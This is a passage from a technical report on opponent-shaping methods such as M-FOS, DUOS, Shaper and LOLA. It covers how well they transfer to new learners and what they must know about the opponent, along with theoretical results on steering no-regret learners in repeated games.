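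| Shaper and game | Conditions in training | Conditions in the test | Payoff in training conditions | Payoff in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, matching pennies | 100 updates, learner's step size 2.5 | 50 matches, step size 25 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| DUOS, prisoner's dilemma | 100 matches, step sizes 1 to 10 | 50 matches, step size 25 | Not compared here | 3.96 |
| Shaper, prisoner's dilemma | 100 matches of 100 rounds | 50 matches of 20 rounds | 3.63 | 2.67 |

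M-FOS earned more than twice as much from a learner whose steps were ten times as large as those of the learners it had trained against. The run length and match format also changed, so step size may not explain the whole increase. The increase is consistent with the theory, in which the optimizer can gain more when the learner takes larger steps.

M-FOS may still have missed a better plan. At a step size of 25, one update can move the simplified learner from even odds to near certainty. A logit learner changes very slowly near certainty, so it would then barely move for the remaining matches. An optimizer that kept matching the learner's favoured side would average about 0.98 (own arithmetic). This figure may not carry over to the real learner, which has five probabilities to adjust, but a shaper trained at the larger step size could have found such a plan.

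DUOS also worked against a faster learner than any it had trained against, and in shorter runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it came first in the tournament after both 10 and 50 matches. Between those two points, its average payoff against the whole field rose from 1.95 to 2.18 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 0.054 to 0.073 in matching pennies.

Shaper, by contrast, did much worse in the shorter format, and versions trained for that format recovered only 31% of the loss on average (my calculation). So the unfamiliar format probably accounts for part of the loss. The rest may come from having less time to shape the learner or from less successful training.

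Some methods may need more episodes than the game allows. Reciprocator, which shapes its opponent through an extra reward tied to the opponent's returns, took about 25 episodes to show an effect in its original Coin Game experiment. The tournament's Coin Game lasted only 16 episodes, and Reciprocator came last.

A shaper may also need to know when a run will end. In the matrix games, M-FOS's network receives both players' last policies but not the episode number, so it can't hold back its harshest play until the end. This matters little in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting against a fully cooperative learner in the last of 100 episodes would raise the shaper's average by only about 0.005 (own arithmetic). It could matter much more in Deng and colleagues' Top–Bottom game, where the optimizer loses its profit if it continues too long.

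## What the shaper must know about its opponent

Under mild conditions, an optimizer that knows the learner's payoffs can secure its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. To earn more, it also has to predict how the learner will react, which usually requires knowing the learner's update rule and current state. Most shapers learn this in training by playing the same kind of learner many times, and they can do badly against a different kind.

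### Payoffs, update rule and current state

A learner's state is whatever it carries over from past play. For a mean-based learner, this is the total payoff each action would have earned so far. For a naive learner, it is the current policy.

Deng and colleagues' Top–Bottom game shows why an optimizer must know more than the payoffs to beat the Stackelberg value, which is 0 in that game. In my own calculation, the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500 against three learners with identical payoffs.

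| Learner | Optimizer's average per round |
|---|---|
| Plays the action with the highest total, no earlier play | 0.9 |
| Projected gradient ascent, starting from equal probabilities | −1.1 |
| Plays the action with the highest total, after 500 earlier rounds of Bottom | −2 |

The gradient learner follows a different rule and switches to Mid soon after the optimizer starts playing Bottom. The last learner follows the same rule as the first but starts with Mid 500 points ahead, and the 500 rounds of Top only just erase that lead. If the optimizer played Top forever, it would average 0 against all three learners in the long run.

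An optimizer can sometimes work out the learner's state without observing it. A mean-based learner's totals depend only on the learner's payoffs and the optimizer's own moves, so an optimizer that has played from the start can calculate them. In the matrix-game experiments, naive learners start from random policies, so a shaper has to observe the policy or infer it from play.

### When the payoffs are unknown

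The optimizer doesn't need to know the learner's exact payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) note in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that the learner's best responses don't change if all its payoffs are multiplied by a positive number, or if an amount that depends only on the optimizer's move is added to them. The optimizer only has to know which best response each of its mixed strategies leads to.

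An optimizer that doesn't know the learner's payoffs may be unable to discover them without a lasting loss. Zhang and colleagues prove this using two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the optimizer uses, there is a no-regret learner against which the optimizer's total shortfall from the Stackelberg value grows in proportion to the number of rounds in one of the two games. This holds even if the optimizer knows that the game is one of these two.

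A variant of the Up–Down game shows how this can happen (own example). In the original game, the learner prefers Right once the optimizer plays Down more than half the time, and the Stackelberg value is 3.5. If the learner's payoff for Right against Down were 4 instead of 1, the learner would prefer Right once the optimizer played Down more than 20% of the time, and the Stackelberg value would be 3.8.

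A learner with the higher payoff can act as if it had the lower one by playing Left whenever the share of Down is below half. If the optimizer tests a 35% share of Down, the learner loses 0.75 per round by doing this. As long as such tests take up a vanishing fraction of the rounds, the learner's average regret still goes to zero, and the optimizer settles for 3.5. To rule out this behaviour, the optimizer has to test in a fixed fraction of the rounds. But if the learner really has the lower payoff, the optimizer earns 1.65 instead of 3.5 in each test round. Testing in 1% of the rounds lowers its average payoff by only about 0.02 per round, but does so for as long as the game lasts.

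If the optimizer knows something about the update rule, it can work out the payoffs from the learner's movements. Suppose the learner in the variant uses Multiplicative Weights with a step size of 0.1. A round of Up lowers the log-odds of Right by 0.1, and a round of Down raises them by 0.4. From the ratio of these changes, the optimizer can infer that the learner is indifferent at 20% Down, even without knowing the step size (own example). Zhang and colleagues prove a more general result for a family of rules that includes Multiplicative Weights, but their optimizer must know the step sizes. It plays each of its actions repeatedly, averages out any noise in the learner's updates, and recovers everything about the payoffs that affects best responses.

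When both players have two actions, the optimizer needs to know only that each update raises the learner's payoff against the optimizer's last mix, which is true of both Multiplicative Weights and projected gradient ascent. The optimizer can then infer the learner's best response from the direction in which the learner moves, so it can use binary search to find the mix that makes the learner indifferent between its two actions. Ten tests locate this mix to within 0.1 percentage points (own arithmetic).

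Once the optimizer has an estimate, it commits to a mix with a safety margin, much like Deng and colleagues' tilted mix. If the learner's regret is of order $f(T)$ and the error in the estimate is of order $g(T)/T$, the optimizer's total shortfall from the Stackelberg value is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T f(T)} + g(T).$$

Zhang and colleagues show that the first term is essentially unavoidable. With regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the shortfall per round shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The tilted mix in the original Up–Down game followed this pattern. Its guaranteed payoff was 0.26 below the Stackelberg value over 10,000 rounds and 0.08 below over a million (my arithmetic).

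### How long the search takes

If the opponent best responded immediately, the optimizer could try mixed strategies one at a time and record each reply. The number of tests would grow only polynomially with the size of the game and the desired accuracy, provided that no relevant best response is confined to a tiny region of mixed strategies. But a real learner's reply also depends on the optimizer's earlier play, and Brown and colleagues studied how much longer this makes the search.

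If the shaper knows only that the learner has low external regret at every stage of play, each test may have to be long enough to outweigh all earlier play. If the first test takes 10 rounds and each further test doubles the length of play, 20 tests take about 5 million rounds (own arithmetic). Projected gradient ascent adapts faster because its regret is low on every interval of play, so tests of moderate length are enough. Brown and colleagues therefore find that the search takes exponential time against the first kind of learner and polynomial time against projected gradient ascent. Their result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because they look for an approximately optimal commitment, and because their learner can't concentrate its regret in a long early test.

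Exponential time is sometimes unavoidable. Brown and colleagues constructed games in which the learner has safe actions that do fairly well against many of the optimizer's actions and give the optimizer a payoff of zero. A mean-based learner plays these safe actions until a single action makes up most of the optimizer's past play, so each test has to be longer than the one before. A learner with no swap regret soon stops playing them, so polynomially many rounds are enough. Mean-based learners, which an optimizer can sometimes exploit for more than the Stackelberg value, may therefore also be the learners whose payoffs are hardest for it to learn.

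The optimizer can save time by looking for a commitment that is only locally optimal, meaning that no small change to it would help much. According to Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang showed how to do this in 2025. Their optimizer changes its play in small steps, so it never has to outweigh the whole record of past play. Under some conditions on the game, the number of rounds needed is polynomial in the size of the game for a fixed accuracy but exponential in the accuracy.

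Being able to pay the opponent would also solve the problem. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider an outsider who can add payments to the learners' rewards. With a single learner, the outsider adjusts the payments to keep the learner's total reward low. On average, the payments come to offset the differences between the learner's own payoffs, which reveals those differences. This works against every no-regret learner in polynomially many rounds. The shapers in the experiments, however, can't make payments and can influence their opponents only through their own moves.

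### Advice that may be wrong

An optimizer may also start with a prediction of its opponent. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) study two kinds of prediction: an estimate of the learner's payoffs, and a simulator that takes any history of play and predicts the learner's next mix. They judge a prediction by how much the optimizer would lose by using it to choose a commitment, so a prediction that is wrong in many details still counts as perfect if it leads to the right commitment.

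With a good simulator, the optimizer can find a nearly optimal commitment in polynomially many interactions, including those with the simulator. This is probably because the optimizer can restart the simulator before each test, so one test doesn't affect the next (own explanation). The simulator must also have low regret. If its errors lead to a commitment that is $\delta$ worse than the best one, the optimizer ends up within $\delta + \varepsilon$ of its Stackelberg value, for a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$.

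An optimizer that doesn't know whether its advice is accurate should ideally come close to the Stackelberg value when it is and have no regret when it isn't. Handina and colleagues show that this is possible in games with two actions per player, if the learner's regret is low on every sufficiently long stretch of play. In the Up–Down variant, an optimizer advised that the learner switches at 20% could test 18% and 22%. If the learner plays Left against the first and Right against the second, the advice is accurate enough (own example).

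In larger games, no method can give both guarantees against all no-regret learners. Checking the advice can also cost as much as doing without it. If the learner's regret is low only on stretches of at least $\phi$ rounds, there are games in which the check takes a number of rounds proportional to

$$\phi \times |A| \times |B|,$$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of actions. With ten actions each and stretches of 100 rounds, that is on the order of 10,000 rounds (own arithmetic). Handina and colleagues do give a method that tries the advice, checks the results and goes back to ordinary learning if they are poor. It guarantees at least the payoff of some outcome that two no-regret learners could have reached, though not necessarily a good one.

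### The cost of computing a plan

Even an optimizer that knows the learner's payoffs, rule and state may find it very hard to compute the best sequence of moves, though it can easily find the best commitment by solving a few linear programs.

Assos and colleagues' 2024 hardness result applied only to opponents using Follow the Leader, which isn't a no-regret algorithm. It also concerned plans whose total payoffs could differ by just one point over the whole game. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis report that Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman removed both limitations in 2025. They showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan's payoff against the no-regret algorithm Multiplicative Weights.

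The 2025 hardness proof covered one learning rule and an optimizer that plays a single action in each round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend it to every deterministic mean-based learner whose threshold for dropping an action shrinks fast enough. They also show that finding a good plan is still hard when the optimizer can mix its actions, even if its result is compared only with the best unmixed sequence.

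The proof builds a game from the problem of choosing as many points of a network as possible with no two directly connected. For each point, the optimizer has an activating action and a harvesting action, and the learner has a rewarding action. The optimizer earns 1 when it harvests a point while the learner plays that point's rewarding action, and 0 otherwise.

In a version with example numbers, a setup phase brings the total of every rewarding action down to −100. Activating a point for 150 rounds raises the total of that point's rewarding action to 50. The learner then plays that action, and the optimizer can collect rewards for about 50 rounds, each of which lowers the total by 1. The learner also has an alarm action for every connection between two points. The alarm's total is 0 after the optimizer has activated one of the points, which does no harm, but it rises to 150 once both have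 been activated. The learner then plays the alarm, and the optimizer earns nothing (own arithmetic, based on the paper's construction). The optimizer can therefore earn a lot only by solving the puzzle, and finding even a roughly optimal solution is NP-hard.

This is a worst-case result. The number of actions in these games grows with the number of rounds. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the guaranteed gap between the best plan and what a fast algorithm can find is at most 1/48 per round, and probably much less (calculated for this report from the paper's constants). Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether planning is also hard against projected gradient ascent, and whether small random changes to the payoffs would make it easier.

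Zero-sum games are much simpler. An optimizer that knows the learner's current mixed strategy can play a best response to it in every round, which earns at least the value of the game each time. Over all rounds, no plan can beat this guarantee by more than the learner's total regret. Against a no-regret learner, the average gap between this greedy play and the best plan therefore shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

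The matrix games in the shaping experiments have two actions per player, so the hardness result doesn't apply to them directly. But it does rule out a fast method for computing nearly optimal plans in all games with mean-based learners, which researchers could otherwise use to check a shaper's plan.

### What each shaper reads

The table shows what five methods use in training and what they take as input once they face an opponent. It draws partly on the comparison by Lee and colleagues.

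| Method | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | No separate training phase | The opponent's payoffs, step size and parameters, or a model fitted to its moves |
| M-FOS, matrix games | Many learning runs, own returns | Both players' last policies |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | Many learning runs, own returns | The state of the game and both players' rewards |
| Shaper | Many learning runs, own returns | Its own history of play |
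| COALA-PG | Many learning runs, own payoffs in all parallel games | Its own history of play |
| DUOS | Many learning runs, exact value of its policy against the opponent's | Both players' moves, its own rewards, payoffs and policy |

LOLA uses all three kinds of knowledge at every update. In the matrix games, M-FOS reads only the state. Shaper, COALA-PG and DUOS have to infer even the state from play.

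DUOS uses more information in training than in deployment. Calculating the exact value of its policy requires the opponent's policy, which is available only in training. DUOS receives its own payoff matrix, so the same update rule can run in a new game, but it has no access to the opponent's payoffs.

### Training as an opponent model

Apart from LOLA, none of these methods accesses the learner's payoffs or update rule in deployment, but the strategies they produce depend on both. M-FOS, for example, trains repeatedly against a learner whose payoffs, update rule and step size stay the same, so the trained network contains an implicit model of that learner.

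This kind of training resembles using a simulator in Handina and colleagues' theorem. The shaper can restart the learner any number of times, and mistakes in training don't lower its payoff in deployment. As with a simulator, the quality of the result depends on how closely the training opponents match the real one.

If this account is right, shapers should lose much of their advantage when the opponent follows a different rule from the learners they trained against. The tournament run by Lee and colleagues mostly supports this. In matching pennies, Shaper, trained against PPO learners, earned only 0.13 against a learner that followed its exact gradient. M-FOS, trained against exact-gradient learners, earned 0.47 against the same opponent, even though that opponent took larger steps than the learners in training. Changing the step size evidently did less harm than changing the rule, though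 the two shapers also differ in what they observe.

DUOS had the broadest training and coped with shorter runs and faster learners, but its transfer from the prisoner's dilemma to new games was uneven. It earned 3.51 in Chicken, well above the 3 each player gets when both swerve. In Stag Hunt it earned 3.36, less than LOLA's 3.74, although both players could have earned 4. Habits that work against a learner with prisoner's dilemma payoffs may be a disadvantage when the two players' interests coincide.

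Learning an opponent model this way also takes a lot of play. One generation of M-FOS's genetic algorithm tests 2,048 networks, each over at least one run of 100 learner updates, for a total of more than 200,000 updates. The Good Shepherd adjusted its policy 10,000 times and simulated 50 learner updates for each adjustment, or half a million in total for the version that computes gradients (both totals are own arithmetic). In deployment, the shaper faces one learner for only 50 or 100 updates.

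A method that guaranteed a nearly optimal plan by trying everything would need far more trials. M-FOS looks at ten probabilities, five for each player, and chooses five new ones. With each rounded to the nearest tenth, there are $11^{15}$, or about 4 quadrillion, combinations of situation and choice to try. If policies remember two rounds instead of one, each player has 21 probabilities, and the number of situations alone exceeds $10^{43}$ (own arithmetic). Neural networks avoid trying every combination by treating similar policies alike. They can find good plans in practice, but with no guarantee that these are the best.

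### What a wrong model costs

LOLA's play against itself in Chicken is the most extreme example. Each player assumes the other is a naive learner who will swerve when faced with a crash, so both go straight. Lu and colleagues report an average of −85.96 per player, which means the players crashed in about 86% of rounds. Either player could have guaranteed itself at least −1 by always swerving (own arithmetic).

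LOLA's model of its opponent also fails against M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma, where the version of M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm earned −0.73 and LOLA earned −2.09. These payoffs imply that LOLA cooperated in 82% of rounds and M-FOS in 36% (own arithmetic). M-FOS had trained against LOLA and so had a suitable model of it, while LOLA assumed that M-FOS would take naive gradient steps. LOLA probably kept cooperating because a naive learner would have responded by cooperating more.

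An opponent trained specifically against DUOS can exploit it. To counter this, Lee and colleagues added six rounds of training. In each round, they froze DUOS's update rule and trained an exploiter against it. The exploiter could see DUOS's current policy and chose its own after each of DUOS's updates. They then trained DUOS for 200 steps against a mixture of opponents that included the exploiters found so far. In matching pennies, the added training lowered DUOS's exploitability, a measure of how much a specially trained opponent can win from it, from 0.376 to 0.144.

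A player who tosses a fair coin in every round has an exploitability of 0 but earns nothing from a naive learner. To profit from a predictable opponent, a shaper has to favour heads or tails, which lets an opponent who foresees this exploit it. The further training covers only the exploiters that the researchers found, so a better-trained exploiter might still win more.

### Guarantees

Deng and colleagues' guarantee covers every no-regret learner. None of the five shapers has a comparable guarantee. Their payoffs were measured against the opponents in the experiments, and a new opponent may respond quite differently.

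A weaker safeguard would be easy to add in the prisoner's dilemma. A shaper could track its total payoff and switch to permanent defection once it had fallen 5 points behind an average of −2 per episode. The episode that triggers the switch can put it at most one point further behind, so it would average at least −2.06 over 100 episodes against any opponent. The rule would rarely interfere with shaping, because tit-for-tat scores −2.04 even against an opponent that always defects and could continue for 125 episodes before reaching the limit (own arithmetic). The safeguard would prevent heavy losses, but the guaranteed payoff is still far below the −0.5 that a commitment can approach against a no-regret learner in the policy game.
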